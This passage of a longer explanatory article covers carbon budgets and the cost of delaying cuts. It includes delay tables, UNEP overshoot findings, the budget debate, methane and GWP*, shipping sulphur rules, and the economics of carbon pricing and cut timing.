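yearly cut = yearly emissions ÷ budget

or 43.3 ÷ 1,035, which is 4.2%.

| Cuts begin at the start of | GtCO2 left for 2 °C | Years to zero, straight line | Year of zero | Steady yearly cut |
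|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1,035 | 48 | 2074 | 4.2% |
| 2032 | 819 | 38 | 2069 | 5.3% |
| 2037 | 602 | 28 | 2064 | 7.2% |
| 2042 | 386 | 18 | 2059 | 11.2% |
| 2047 | 169 | 8 | 2054 | 25.6% |

The first five years of delay raise the required yearly cut in emissions by about one percentage point, and the last five raise it by fourteen. For scale, the oil shock of 2026 reduced emissions from oil by 1.9% and total fossil emissions by 0.4%.

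Thomas Stocker, a climate physicist at the University of Bern, described this pattern in 2013 in *The Closing Door of Climate Targets*. The longer emissions cuts are delayed, the faster they must be to meet a given temperature target, and the required rate rises without limit. Each target therefore has a date after which no achievable rate of cuts will meet it, and the lowest targets become unreachable first.

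In *Impact of delay in reducing carbon dioxide emissions* (2014), Stocker and Myles Allen asked instead how much higher the temperature would peak if cuts started later but were no faster. With present numbers and emissions flat until cuts begin, waiting one year before cutting by 4.2% a year adds 43.3 GtCO2 to total emissions and about 0.02 °C to peak warming. The added warming is 0.01 to 0.03 °C over the range the IPCC gave for TCRE in 2013.

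A year's delay adds more warming if emissions are growing, because the cuts then start from a higher level. If emissions were still rising by 1.7% a year, a year's delay would add 44 GtCO2 during that year and another 18 over the following decades of cuts. Peak warming would rise by about 0.028 °C, over 40% more than with flat emissions. Allen and Stocker, writing when emissions were growing fast, found that the peak warming to which the world was committing itself was rising by about 2% a year, at the same rate as cumulative emissions and much faster than the temperature itself. Growth has slowed since then, so each year of delay adds less warming than it would have, but it still adds a full year's emissions.

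Each year of delay adds about 0.02 °C of warming. That is too small to feel and far smaller than the ordinary variation from one year to the next, but it accumulates. *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (Mail & Guardian, 2026) reports an estimate by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) that five years of emissions at current levels releases about 200 GtCO2 and raises peak warming by around 0.1 °C.

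For 1.5 °C, the same formulas give cuts that are hardly realistic as policy. With 150 GtCO2 left at the start of 2027, emissions falling in a straight line would have to reach zero before the end of 2033. Cutting by the same percentage each year would require cuts of 29% a year. In September 2026 UNEP found only one pathway within the budget, in which global emissions would have had to fall steadily from 2025 to zero by 2031, as Health Policy Watch reported. The June 2025 estimate of 130 GtCO2 gives almost the same date, since a straight-line fall from 42 GtCO2 a year would use up that budget in a little over six years (2 × 130 / 42).

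### After the budget is spent

UNEP reports each year on the gap between what governments have promised and what their temperature goals require. In the October 2026 edition, it said that going well past 1.5 °C was "now imminent and unavoidable". Earlier goals had allowed for "no or limited" overshoot, which meant at most about 0.1 °C, and UNEP no longer considers that possible.

The Global Carbon Project published its estimate of the remaining budget, 150 GtCO2, three weeks later. Physics does not rule out staying within it. UNEP's finding that overshoot is unavoidable is a judgement about how fast societies can close power stations, replace vehicles and stop clearing forests, and nobody expects them to finish within seven years. Even if the true budget were 200 GtCO2 larger, a straight-line decline to zero emissions would last only nine years longer.

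In UNEP's lowest-overshoot pathway, warming peaks at about 1.7 to 1.8 °C around the middle of the century and then falls. Greenhouse gas emissions have to be 18% below their 2025 level by 2030, 45% below by 2035 and 69% below by 2040. ETV Bharat's *World Must Cut Greenhouse Gas Emissions 45% By 2035* (2026) gives the average cut as 5.7% a year up to 2035, compared with about 5% in the pathways of the IPCC's last assessment. This increase is consistent with the delay table. Getting from 45% to 69% between 2035 and 2040 takes cuts of almost 11% a year. Even then, UNEP estimates only about a 50% chance that warming will be back at 1.5 °C by 2100.

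Emissions beyond the budget create what is often called a carbon debt, the carbon dioxide that someone must later remove from the air to bring the temperature back down. UNEP estimates that returning to 1.5 °C would require removing about 320 GtCO2 over this century. At 0.45 °C per 1,000 GtCO2, that would lower the temperature by only about 0.14 °C, while the pathway requires a fall of 0.2 to 0.3 °C. Falling methane emissions presumably provide some of the remaining cooling.

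Removing 320 GtCO2 between 2027 and 2100 would mean removing about 4.3 GtCO2 a year on average. Global Carbon Project figures imply that newly planted forests already take up about 1.9 GtCO2 a year, half of what permanent deforestation releases. Newer methods, such as machines that filter CO2 from the air, currently remove at most about 2 million tonnes a year, which is less than 30 minutes of fossil emissions. They would have to grow about a thousandfold to supply even half of the 4.3 GtCO2.

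Bringing the temperature back down after exceeding the budget may also require removing more CO2 than the excess emitted. A budget treats a tonne removed as the exact opposite of a tonne emitted. Forster and colleagues think this is probably right for small exceedances, but some model studies find that it holds less well for larger ones. Schleussner and colleagues add that the climate could respond more strongly than the central estimate, in which case a removal programme sized for that estimate would fall short. They identified a need for several hundred GtCO2 of removal capacity as insurance, but doubted that people could build it, for technical, economic and environmental reasons.

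Governments have not yet pledged enough to bring warming back to 1.5 °C this century. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7 °C of warming in 2100 under current policies and 1.9 °C in its most optimistic case, in which governments carry out every pledge they have announced. UNEP's projections are similar, at 2.8 °C under current policies and about 2.1 °C if countries meet their pledges and net-zero targets.

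Sources now disagree on whether 1.5 °C is still a goal. UNEP wants governments to keep it as the temperature to return to by 2100. But the headline of UNRIC's *Climate* (2026), a page about UNEP's September report from the UN's information centre for Western Europe, calls the goal "no longer viable". Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) argues that the report offers too little on solutions and hardly mentions phasing out fossil fuels. Climate Action Tracker argues that warming must fall well below 1.5 °C, to around 1.2 or 1.3 °C, and keep falling after 2100.

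A tonne of CO₂ emitted after the budget has run out adds about as much warming as one emitted before, but someone then has to remove it if the world is to get back to 1.5 °C.

### Critics and defenders of budgets

Some climate researchers have argued that carbon budgets are a poor guide for politicians. In *Beyond carbon budgets* (2018), Glen Peters of the climate research centre CICERO in Oslo wrote that one study found 20 more years of emissions at the current rate would be compatible with 1.5 °C, while another found the budget already used up. He thought both results were defensible because the studies made different but reasonable choices about how to define warming and what to include. He advised against looking for a single correct budget.

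Oliver Geden, a political scientist in Berlin, made a more political case the same year in *Politically informed advice for climate action*. He argued that a carbon budget is less of a hard limit than it looks, because experts keep recalculating it and can also enlarge it by assuming that people will remove carbon dioxide later. Politicians learn from this that the limit can move, and put off cuts without having to admit that they have missed it. Geden had already proposed in 2016, in *An actionable climate target*, that governments aim for net-zero emissions instead, because a country can tell whether it is moving towards zero without knowing anything about TCRE.

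Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), an article on the October report, links to the site's 2016 story on an earlier edition, which gave the world only three years to save the 1.5 °C target. Ten years later, the Global Carbon Project says that less than four years of emissions remain. The first number is a deadline for action and the second is a quantity of carbon dioxide, but a minister who remembers the first might understandably not panic at the second.

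It is much harder to show that budgets caused the postponement. Climate Action Tracker finds that government action as a whole has stalled for five years in a row, while many governments had the kind of net-zero target that Geden recommended. Politicians seem able to put off cuts under both budgets and net-zero targets. UNEP's temperature projections also have the same weakness as budgets. Its 2025 report projected that pledges would lead to 2.3–2.5 °C of warming, down from 2.6–2.8 °C the year before, but PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* notes that changes in method accounted for 0.1 °C of the drop. In 2026 the projection for pledges was back at 2.6 °C.

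Kevin Anderson, a climate scientist at the University of Manchester, is probably the best-known defender of carbon budgets, which he values because they show when climate promises fall short. In *A factor of two* (2020), he, John Broderick and Isak Stoddard took a global budget that fits the Paris Agreement, worked out fair shares for Britain and Sweden, and compared these with the two countries' climate plans. Both countries had a reputation for ambition, yet planned to emit at least twice their share. The paper found that rich countries would have to cut emissions by more than 10% a year from 2020 unless they relied on removing carbon dioxide on a vast scale. A reader with a different idea of a fair share will get a different number, since physics doesn't determine how to divide a budget between countries. But the dispute is then about fairness, as it should be, and a government can no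 longer settle it by setting a target for a distant year.

A net-zero date alone does not determine how much CO2 the world emits before reaching it. If emissions fall in a straight line from the start of 2027 to zero in 2050, they add up to about 500 GtCO2. If they stay flat until 2040 and then fall to zero in ten years, they add up to about 780 GtCO2, and the world ends up about 0.13 °C warmer. Both paths meet a 2050 net-zero target, and the difference shows only when total emissions are counted, which is the strongest argument Anderson's side has. Geden's proposal could meet it by adding targets for the years in between, although anyone who sets those targets will need some idea of what total emissions should be.

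How much the revisions matter depends on how much budget is left. For 1.5 °C, the uncertainty of about 200 GtCO2 from other pollutants is larger than the remaining budget, so a government cannot use the figure to plan its emissions and can only conclude that almost nothing is left. For 2 °C, the same 200 GtCO2 in either direction means that the steady yearly cut, estimated at 4.2%, could be anywhere from 3.5% to 5.2%. Global emissions are still rising by 0.3% a year, so a plan for either end of that range would have to start by reversing the rise.

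## Methane and sulphur dioxide: pollution whose effect fades

The allowance for pollutants other than carbon dioxide in the 1.5 °C budget depends mainly on methane, which warms the planet, and sulphur dioxide, which cools it. Methane breaks down in the air over a few decades, and the haze that sulphur dioxide forms lasts only days to weeks. Their effect on temperature therefore depends on current and recent emissions, so delaying cuts in them does a different kind of damage from delaying cuts in carbon dioxide.

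### What remains of a year's methane

Methane escapes from cattle, rice fields, landfill sites, coal mines and gas pipes, and reactions in the air slowly turn it into carbon dioxide and water. In its 2021 report, the IPCC put the lifetime of an added amount at 11.8 years, give or take 1.8. Lifetime here means the time in which the amount shrinks to 37% of its original size, so

share left after t years = e^(−t ÷ 11.8)

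About 18% of one extra year's methane emissions remains after 20 years, and about 1.4% after 50. The 20-year figure is between 14% and 23% across the IPCC's range for methane's lifetime. Methane decays at about 8% a year, close to the 10% in the first worked example.

Nitrous oxide, which comes mostly from fertilised soil, fades much more slowly than methane or sulphur dioxide. Its lifetime is 109 years, so 63% of a year's emissions is still in the atmosphere after 50 years. For decisions about this century, it behaves more like carbon dioxide than like methane.

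Because methane decays, steady emissions would raise its concentration only until the air held 11.8 years' worth of emissions, and four-fifths of that rise would happen in the first 20 years. But emissions have grown, and Forster and colleagues report a concentration of 1,936 parts per billion in 2025, 70 more than in 2019.

Temperature lags behind the concentration of methane in the air. According to Skeptical Science's *A “controversial” methane metric?*, the warming from a burst of methane is almost gone after a century, while the warming from carbon dioxide persists. Steady methane emissions still cause a little extra warming each decade, because the deep ocean takes a long time to adjust. In the model used in Rogelj and Schleussner's *Unintentional unfairness when applying new greenhouse gas emissions metrics at country level* (2019), methane emissions had to fall by about 10% over 20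 years to hold the warming from methane constant. Holding the warming from carbon dioxide constant requires cutting its emissions to net zero.

### Two ways to compare the gases

Governments report greenhouse gases in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, usually converting them with GWP100, the global warming potential over 100 years. A gas's GWP100 is the extra heat that a tonne of it traps over a century, divided by the extra heat that a tonne of carbon dioxide traps in the same time. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Which methane GWP value do I use?* gives the IPCC's current figure for methane by itself as 27.9.

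The IPCC also gives separate figures of 29.8 for methane from fossil fuels and 27.0 for methane from living sources such as cattle. The difference is almost exactly the 2.75 tonnes of carbon dioxide that a tonne of methane turns into. Grass recently took the carbon in a cow's methane out of the air, but the carbon in leaking natural gas is new to the air, so a gas leak leaves a small permanent addition of carbon dioxide after the methane has gone.

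GWP100 gives a tonne of methane the same value whether it comes from an old source or a new one. Cain, Shine and colleagues (2021), in *Comment on ‘Unintentional unfairness when applying new greenhouse gas emissions metrics’*, use three sources that each emit one tonne a year to show the problem. The first has done so for decades, so its emissions mostly replace methane that is breaking down. The second has just started, so it adds to the amount in the air. The third has just come down from two tonnes a year, so the amount it keeps in the air is shrinking.

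Allen, Shine and colleagues (2018), in *A solution to the misrepresentations of CO2-equivalent emissions of short-lived climate pollutants*, proposed an alternative, GWP*, which depends mostly on how the emission rate has changed. Cain, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Improved calculation of warming-equivalent emissions for short-lived climate pollutants*, revised it. With emissions in ordinary GWP100 tonnes, the revised formula for a short-lived gas is

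warming-equivalent emissions = 4 × (this year's emissions) − 3.75 × (emissions 20 years ago)

For methane, GWP* adds a quarter of this year's CO2-equivalent emissions to 3.75 times their change over the past 20 years. The result is the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause about the same warming, so people can add it to a running total of carbon dioxide emissions and multiply by TCRE to estimate the warming.

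| Source of 1 tonne of methane a year | GWP100 | GWP*, first 20 years | GWP*, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged for decades | 28 | 7 | 7 |
| New | 28 | 112 | 7 |
| Just halved from 2 tonnes | 28 | −98 | 7 |

GWP100 and GWP* both convert methane emissions into equivalent tonnes of carbon dioxide. GWP100 overstates the warming from an old methane source by a factor of four and understates the warming from a new one by the same factor for its first 20 years. Over a century, the two methods give the same total for a new source. In slides by the IPCC's physical-science group, which use a GWP100 of 27, a new source emitting one tonne of methane a year adds up to the equivalent of 2,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide under either method. With GWP*, 80% of that total falls in the first 20 years.

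### What a late methane cut costs

Forster and colleagues put human methane emissions in 2024 at 9.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Halving them in one step, but a year later than possible, would add 4.65 billion tonnes. Under the GWP* formula, this extra methane has the same warming effect as 18.6 GtCO2 at first, but only 1.2 GtCO2 after 20 years. At 0.45 °C per 1,000 GtCO2, the delay would add about 0.008 °C at first and 0.0005 °C in the long run. Halving carbon dioxide emissions a year late would add 0.010 °C of warming that does not fade.

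| Halving emissions 20 years late | Extra warming when the cut comes | Extra warming 20 years after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Methane | 0.17 °C | 0.01 °C |
| Carbon dioxide | 0.19 °C | 0.19 °C |

The formula removes each year's warming in a single step, but the real decline is gradual, so the last methane figure is somewhat too low. No reasonable correction would remove the contrast between the rows.

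The effect of delaying methane cuts on peak warming depends on when the delay happens. If warming peaks in 2050, 13% of the methane that people emit in 2026 will still be in the air then, compared with 65% of the methane they emit in 2045. Methane's contribution to the peak therefore depends mostly on emissions in the two decades or so before it. Putting off methane cuts for some years would have little effect on a peak that far away, but nobody knows the date of the peak, which depends on when carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero. The delay would also make the world warmer in the meantime.

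A permanent cut in the rate of methane emissions has the same kind of effect on temperature as a one-time cut in total carbon dioxide emissions. The IPCC slides equate a permanent reduction of 50 million tonnes of methane a year with avoiding 150 GtCO2 once, about three and a half years of carbon dioxide emissions at the present rate. But the methane cut offsets carbon dioxide emissions only once, and after it has taken effect, each further year of those emissions raises the temperature as before.

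Some of the damage from cutting methane emissions late also outlasts the gas. The ocean absorbed about 91% of the extra heat that the planet took up between 1971 and 2018, and that heat makes the water expand. The heat leaves slowly, so sea level stays higher long after the methane that trapped the heat has gone.

### Is GWP* fair?

Rogelj and Schleussner accept that GWP* describes global warming well, but they object to applying it to single countries, because each country's own past emissions then become its starting point. They call this "grandfathering", which means giving people a right to keep polluting because they already do. Their figures for methane emissions per person in 2015, in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, show how much this matters.

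| | GWP100 | GWP* (early version) |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 8.3 | 0.9 |
| United States | 2.3 | −1.8 |
| European Union | 1.0 | −2.2 |
| China | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Senegal | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The United States emitted almost three times as much methane per person as Senegal, yet its GWP* figure is negative because its emissions had fallen. Rogelj and Schleussner worry that governments would treat such negative figures as permission to emit carbon dioxide. For example, if New Zealand halved its methane emissions between 2015 and 2035, it could claim an additional carbon dioxide budget of about 2.5 times its 2015 emissions. When they compared each country's emissions with an equal per-person share of global methane emissions, New Zealand's figure was up to 40 times higher than under standard GWP*.

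Cain and colleagues, several of whom had developed GWP*, replied that the measure describes warming and leaves open who should bear responsibility for it. A country's methane has warmed the planet roughly in proportion to its current emission rate, so GWP* can also be used to count past responsibility. They argued that dividing up a carbon dioxide budget according to current emissions is grandfathering too. Few people ask rich countries to undo the warming from their past carbon dioxide. In their view, GWP* makes visible the ethical question of whether to ask this of methane emitters.

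They also noted that Rogelj and Schleussner seemed to have used an early version of the formula, which counts constant emissions as zero. With the revised version, the table's figures imply nearly 3 tonnes for a New Zealander and about 2 for a Chinese person. The American figure would still be negative, at about −0.8, so the correction only partly answers the objection.

The reply is convincing about the physics, and the unfairness does come from the date when the counting starts. If a country's account begins when it first kept cattle, the negative years only reduce a large positive total. But a government with large herds has an incentive to start the account today. Any carbon dioxide emissions it then justified by a methane cut would be permanent, while the cut would last only as long as later governments kept the herds small. Separate targets for each gas, which Cain and colleagues mention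 as one option, would avoid that trade.

### Sulphur dioxide and the ships

Sulphur dioxide comes mainly from burning coal and oil. The particles in its haze also brighten clouds by giving them more droplets. *Surface temperature effects of recent reductions in shipping SO2 emissions* (Watson-Parris, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that particles from human activity offset about 0.5 °C of greenhouse warming (range 0.22 to 0.96 °C). Forster and colleagues find that the main greenhouse gases alone had caused more than 1.6 °C of warming by 2025, although total human-caused warming was 1.37 °C.

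Rain quickly washes out the particles that sulphur dioxide forms, so their cooling lasts only while people keep polluting. When the pollution stops, the warming it hid appears.

Shipping provided a test. On 1 January 2020, the International Maritime Organization lowered the limit on sulphur in ships' fuel from 3.5% to 0.5% to protect public health. Ships emitted 10.4 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide in 2019 and 2.0 million in 2020, a fall equal to about a tenth of the world total.

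Most recent models estimate that the 2020 limit on sulphur in ship fuel lets the planet absorb an extra 0.07 to 0.15 watts per square metre, compared with 2.37 from all the carbon dioxide people have added. Jordan and Henry, in *IMO2020 Regulations Accelerate Global Warming by up to 3 Years in UKESM1*, put it at 0.139. The three years in their title correspond to about 0.08 °C at the present rate of warming.

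Watson-Parris and colleagues ran a climate model 18 times with the old ship emissions and 18 times with the new ones. In the simulations, the rule warmed the planet by an average of 0.03 °C over 2020–2040, with a range of −0.09 to 0.19 °C, so they could not tell the effect from natural variation. When they drew ten of the 18 pairs at random, the estimate could fall anywhere from 0.05 °C of cooling to 0.05 °C of warming. This helps explain why another group, using the same model and ten runs, had reported 0.2 °C of warming by 2030. The effect was largest around 2029, nearly a decade after the rule, because the ocean warms slowly even when the haze clears in weeks.

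Smith, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Modelling Studies Systematically Underestimate the Warming from IMO2020 Shipping Regulations*, argue that the rules' true warming effect is two to four times the usual estimate of 0.10 watts. Measurements of ship exhaust show mostly tiny sulphate particles, while the models assume larger ones. The same mass of sulphur makes 10 to 79 times as many particles at the smaller sizes, which brightens clouds more. With smaller particles, their model gave 0.19 to 0.31 watts, and up to 0.41 when they also raised the share of sulphur emitted directly as particles.

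In the open review of the preprint, one referee thought the conclusion might be overstated for a study with a single model. Another, Robert Wood of the University of Washington, found the results clear and important, but pointed out that the model's clouds gained water where satellites had shown them losing it. The top of the range, 0.41 watts, looks too high for another reason. By the rule of thumb that Watson-Parris and colleagues use, it would cause roughly 0.2 to 0.3 °C of warming within seven years. That is at least as much as all human activity causes in seven years at the present rate, so greenhouse gases would have to account for none of the warming.

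If the shipping rule had taken effect a year later, people near ports and shipping lanes would have breathed dirty air for another year, and the warming masked by the pollution would have appeared about a year later. By mid-century the temperature would have been almost the same either way.

### Methane, sulphur dioxide and the four questions

The harm from methane and sulphur dioxide depends on how fast they have been emitted recently, over the past few decades for methane and the past few weeks for the haze that sulphur dioxide forms. However, the heat stored in the sea and the carbon dioxide left by fossil methane do build up.

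Methane spreads through the whole atmosphere, so emissions from different countries in the same year can be added together. Governments can therefore share out a yearly amount of methane, but a fixed all-time total would make little sense, because hardly any of the methane emitted in 1975, for example, was still in the air in 2025. The effect of sulphur dioxide also depends on where it is emitted. A tonne from a ship cools more than a tonne emitted in many other places, because it brightens clean clouds over dark water.

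Both pollutants disappear without anyone removing them, so a cut in methane is enough to bring down some of the warming it has caused.

During a delay, methane emissions can grow even if people emit no more, because wetlands release more methane as they warm. Forster and colleagues cite a study that found wetlands emitted 6 to 7 million tonnes more methane a year in 2010–2019 than in the previous decade, an increase equal to about 2% of human methane emissions. Sulphur dioxide has no such feedback, and cleaner air can add no more warming than the haze now masks.

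## The economics of a fixed total: when delay costs more

Peak warming depends on total emissions and hardly at all on their timing, so people can make up for delayed cuts. If they put off a million tonnes of cuts this year and cut an extra million tonnes later, before warming peaks, total emissions will be the same and peak warming will be about the same. A carbon budget therefore limits total emissions but doesn't determine when people should cut them. Economists address the timing by comparing the cost of cuts at different dates.

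### One hundred units in two decades

Suppose people must cut 100 units of emissions over two decades, and each decade's cuts cost the square of their size, so doubling a cut quadruples its cost. Costs rise faster than the cuts because people make the cheapest cuts first, and because rapid change causes shortages of electricians, factories and windy sites for turbines. An even split costs 50² + 50² = 5,000. Leaving everything to the second decade costs 100² = 10,000.

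A later bill is easier to pay than a present one because money set aside today earns interest. At 5% a year, about 61 invested now covers a bill of 100 in ten years. Reducing future costs to reflect this interest is called discounting. The last column of the table applies it to the second decade's costs.

| Cut in first decade | Cut in second decade | Cost | Cost with later bills discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
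| 0 | 100 | 10,000 | 6,139 |
| 25 | 75 | 6,250 | 4,078 |
| 38 | 62 | 5,288 | 3,804 |
| 50 | 50 | 5,000 | 4,035 |
| 100 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Even after discounting, waiting a decade costs 52% more than the even split. The cheapest plan postpones some work, with 38 units in the first decade and 62 in the second. Rushing costs more than any other choice in the table.

The penalty for waiting comes entirely from the assumption that large cuts cost disproportionately more. If every unit cost 50, the total would be 5,000 in either decade, and discounting would reduce the cost of waiting to about 3,070. Anyone who claims that delay is expensive therefore has to show that fast cuts cost more per tonne than slow ones.

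There is some evidence for this. Dietz and Venmans, in *Cumulative carbon emissions and economic policy* (a 2018 working paper, published in a journal in 2019), examined the energy models in the IPCC's previous round of reports. In those models, the cost of the last tonne cut, as a share of world output, rises in roughly a straight line with the size of the cut, so the total cost rises with the square, as in the example. They warn that costs would probably rise faster if people made a large cut all at once, because technology would have no time to improve.

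Long-lived equipment adds to the cost of waiting. A coal plant built during the first decade can run for decades, so people who cut later must either let it emit or close it early and lose the investment. Dietz and Venmans cite an estimate that the power plants standing in 2012 would emit 307 GtCO2 over the rest of their lives, about seven years of total world emissions at the present rate. When they included these emissions in their model of the cheapest climate policy, warming a century from now rose from 1.7 to 1.9 °C. That test leaves out vehicles, factories and anything else people build while they wait.

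The later cuts may also never happen. Suppose governments in the second decade deliver only half the cuts that the plan leaves to them. Total cuts would then reach 75 of the 100 units under an even split, but only 50 after a decade of waiting. Governments would also be more tempted to fall short after waiting, because the last unit would cost about 200 to cut, compared with 100 under the even split. Climate Action Tracker finds that government action has stalled for five years in a row, which gives little reason to assume that governments will deliver in full.

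The best argument for waiting is that technology gets cheaper. If the cost of cuts fell by 3% a year whatever people did, the cheapest plan would make 31 units of cuts in the first decade instead of 38, and leaving them all until the second would still cost 45% more than this plan. But some of the fall in costs comes from building and using the technology, so waiting for cheaper solar panels may slow the fall in their cost. *Commit to a Credible Path of Rising CO2 Prices* recommends a renewable energy subsidy to address this, and rejects a temporary spike in the carbon price.

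### A price that rises with the interest rate

In the cheapest plan, the last unit cut in the first decade costs about 76 and the last in the second costs about 124. The ratio is 1.63, which is how much money grows in ten years at 5% interest. If the last unit in the second decade cost 150 instead, people could spend 76 to cut one more unit now and avoid a later cost worth 92 today. They would save money by moving cuts from the second decade to the first until the ratio fell to 1.63.

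A government can get the same result by charging for each tonne emitted, since companies will cut emissions wherever that costs less than paying the charge. If the total is fixed and the only aim is to minimize the cost of cuts, the charge should rise each year at the interest rate. Economists call this the Hotelling rule, after Harold Hotelling, who showed that a mine owner will leave ore in the ground only if its value grows as fast as money in the bank. The same reasoning applies to the unused part of a carbon budget.

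At 5% interest, the price doubles about every 14 years. At a lower rate, the price starts higher and rises more slowly. At 2%, the cheapest plan in the example has 45 units in the first decade. Much of the disagreement about how fast to cut is therefore about how much to discount the future.

The rule also assumes that companies believe prices will rise as planned. If they expect a future government to drop the charge, they will keep building equipment that is profitable only without it. *Cumulative Carbon Emissions and Climate Change*, a paper from the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies, criticises carbon markets for combining a very low price now with the prospect of rapid rises later. It argues that present emissions should count for much more because emissions are cumulative and irreversible. The Hotelling rule allows a low starting price only if the later rises are steep enough to keep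 emissions within the budget. If those rises never come, the market will have allowed too many emissions.

### How much pollution is best?

The example assumed a fixed total of 100 units. Keeler, Spence and Zeckhauser (1972), in *The Optimal Control of Pollution*, asked how much pollution a society should accept when using a pollutant brings benefits but its accumulated stock does harm. One of their examples was the insecticide DDT. Farmers gain from spraying it, but what remains in the environment harms people. In their model, nobody can remove it.

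They found a critical stock above which the best policy is a complete ban. Once the stock decays to that level, farmers can start spraying again and gradually increase their use until they add as much as decay removes. If the stock starts below the critical level, limited use is best from the beginning.

The critical level, the stock at which a ban becomes worthwhile, depends mainly on the decay rate. The faster a pollutant decays, the higher this level is and the less likely a ban is to be the best policy. Noise is the extreme case because it disappears at once. DDT decays so slowly that Keeler and colleagues thought a complete ban might be close to the best policy.

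Without decay, use must eventually fall to zero, as with carbon dioxide, but this still leaves open how large the stock should become first.

Keeler and colleagues concluded that pollution generally did not call for drastic measures and that overreaction was a significant danger. They preferred a controlled reduction to the best level, though they believed pollution was far above it. They accepted that a ban may be the best policy if officials cannot enforce a partial limit. Their preference for gradual change makes sense when harm rises smoothly, as it does in their models. It is harder to defend for a pollutant that could trigger a sudden and irreversible change, such as the loss of an ice sheet.

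### A yearly price or a yearly quota

Governments have to set policy before they know what the cuts will cost. A price per tonne fixes the cost of the last tonne cut but leaves emissions uncertain, while a quota with tradable permits fixes emissions but leaves the cost uncertain. With a price, companies cut less in years when cutting is expensive and more when it is cheap, which lowers the average cost.

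In 1974, Martin Weitzman found that a quota on pollution works better than a price when the damage from each further tonne rises steeply with emissions, because a small excess then does great harm, and that a price works better when the damage per tonne hardly changes. Newell and Pizer extended his analysis to pollutants that accumulate.

The damage per tonne of carbon dioxide hardly changes within a year, because the stock is so much larger than one year's addition. Newell and Pizer put the extra carbon in the air in 1998 at 170 billion tonnes, 34 times the yearly net addition.

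They estimated that over one year, a price would be worth $520 million more than a quota. Over forty years the advantage was $35 billion, which made the price more than twice as valuable as the quota. For the two to be equally good over one year, the damage per tonne would have to rise 7,300 times as steeply as they assumed. Over forty years, it would have to rise 360 times as steeply.

Newell and Pizer make two assumptions that favour prices more than later research would. They discount at 5% a year, and they let the extra carbon dioxide decay by 0.83% a year, although the warming it causes hardly fades. Without decay, their formula for a single year gives about 4,400 instead of 7,300. If the discount rate is also lowered to 3.1%, the central value in Dietz and Venmans, the formula gives about 1,100, which is still a very wide margin. But without decay, a discount rate of 2.5% or less would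 reverse the result. They assume that the damage curve gets 2.5% steeper every year, so discounting would no longer outweigh that growth, and the harm from any extra carbon would add up without limit.

Quotas also become more attractive relative to prices when a cost surprise lasts for years. Under a carbon price, the extra emissions from an expensive year are largely offset if a cheap year follows, but a run of expensive years leaves a lasting excess in the air. Berreby, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Prices versus Quantities Revisited*, argue that lasting cost changes matter as much to the choice as the steepness of the damage curve. A lasting fall in the cost of clean technology lowers future emissions, which reduces the damage that a tonne emitted today will do, so the right carbon price changes too.

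The case for a price applies to single years. Over longer periods, a government still has to raise the price if emissions drift above the budget. Newell and Pizer also say that a nearby threshold would call for immediate quotas. People who think the world must not cross 1.5 °C are describing such a threshold, with less than four years of emissions left before it.

### The price when warming follows the total

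Dietz and Venmans ask what carbon price does the most good when warming follows cumulative emissions. They assume damage rises with the square of warming, with 2 °C costing 2% of world output and 4 °C costing 8%. The best price equals the social cost of carbon, which is the value today of all the damage one more tonne will do.

In Dietz and Venmans's central case, that price starts at $44 a tonne and reaches $59 after ten years and $185 after fifty. It rises by 3.0% a year at first, while the economy grows by about 2.5%. In some earlier models the price grew only as fast as the economy. Their price rises faster because each tonne causes the same amount of warming however much people have already emitted, and each further bit of warming does more damage than the one before.

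The model gives 3.4 °C as the best peak warming, well above the Paris limits, but this figure depends heavily on uncertain inputs. If 2 °C of warming reduces output by 4%, the best peak falls to 1.7 °C. Dietz and Venmans say there is little direct evidence on the size of the damage. They also assume that productivity keeps growing at 2% a year regardless of climate change.

Near-term policy in the model is much less sensitive to the damage assumption. Warming a century from now is 1.7 °C in the central case, 1.3 °C if damage is high and 2.2 °C if it is low. In all three cases, people cut emissions early and warming approaches its peak slowly. Because a tonne of carbon dioxide reaches nearly its full yearly damage within a decade and stays there, avoiding emissions is worthwhile from the start, even for a society that will eventually accept more than 3 °C. Actual warming is much faster than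 in the model. At about 0.02 °C a year from carbon dioxide alone, it would go from 1.37 °C in 2025 to 1.7 °C in under twenty years.

Dietz and Venmans then add a 2 °C limit on warming. The carbon price becomes the social cost of carbon plus a premium that keeps emissions within the budget. This premium rises at the discount rate, following the Hotelling rule.

| Years from the start | Social cost of carbon | Premium for the 2 °C limit | Carbon price |
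|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $41 | $4 | $45 |
| 10 | $55 | $5 | $60 |
| 50 | $170 | $23 | $193 |
| 100 | $641 | $150 | $791 |

Most studies of climate targets ignore climate damage and look only for the cheapest way to stay within the limit. When Dietz and Venmans do the same, the whole carbon price follows the Hotelling rule. Emissions start 44% higher than on the path that also counts damage, then fall to zero sooner. Both paths have the same total emissions and peak warming, but the path that ignores damage is warmer for decades before the peak.

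The 100-unit example also left out this harm. If each unit delayed to the second decade caused 20 worth of damage in the meantime, the cheapest plan would have 44 units in the first decade instead of 38.

### Can people use the climate's slowness to wait?

Lemoine and Rudik (2017) argue in *Steering the Climate System* that the Hotelling rule is wrong for the climate because the planet takes time to warm. If temperature trails far behind carbon dioxide, people can let the concentration exceed the level that would eventually break the warming limit, and let the oceans and plants bring it back down before the temperature catches up. The cheapest policy then delays cuts and allows more emissions in total. Its carbon tax grows more slowly than the interest rate, and eventually peaks and falls. They conclude that models with a Hotelling price overestimate the cost of limiting warming.

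Mattauch, Matthews and colleagues (2020) replied in the same journal that there is no substantial lag between emissions and warming for policy to exploit. Two of them, Damon Matthews and Susan Solomon, were among the climate scientists behind the 2009 findings on cumulative and irreversible warming. In a model that matches the range of results from large climate models, the least-cost carbon price for limiting warming to 2 °C starts high and rises at the interest rate. *Steering the climate system* (Mattauch 2018), a longer version of the comment, reports the same result for a range of targets.

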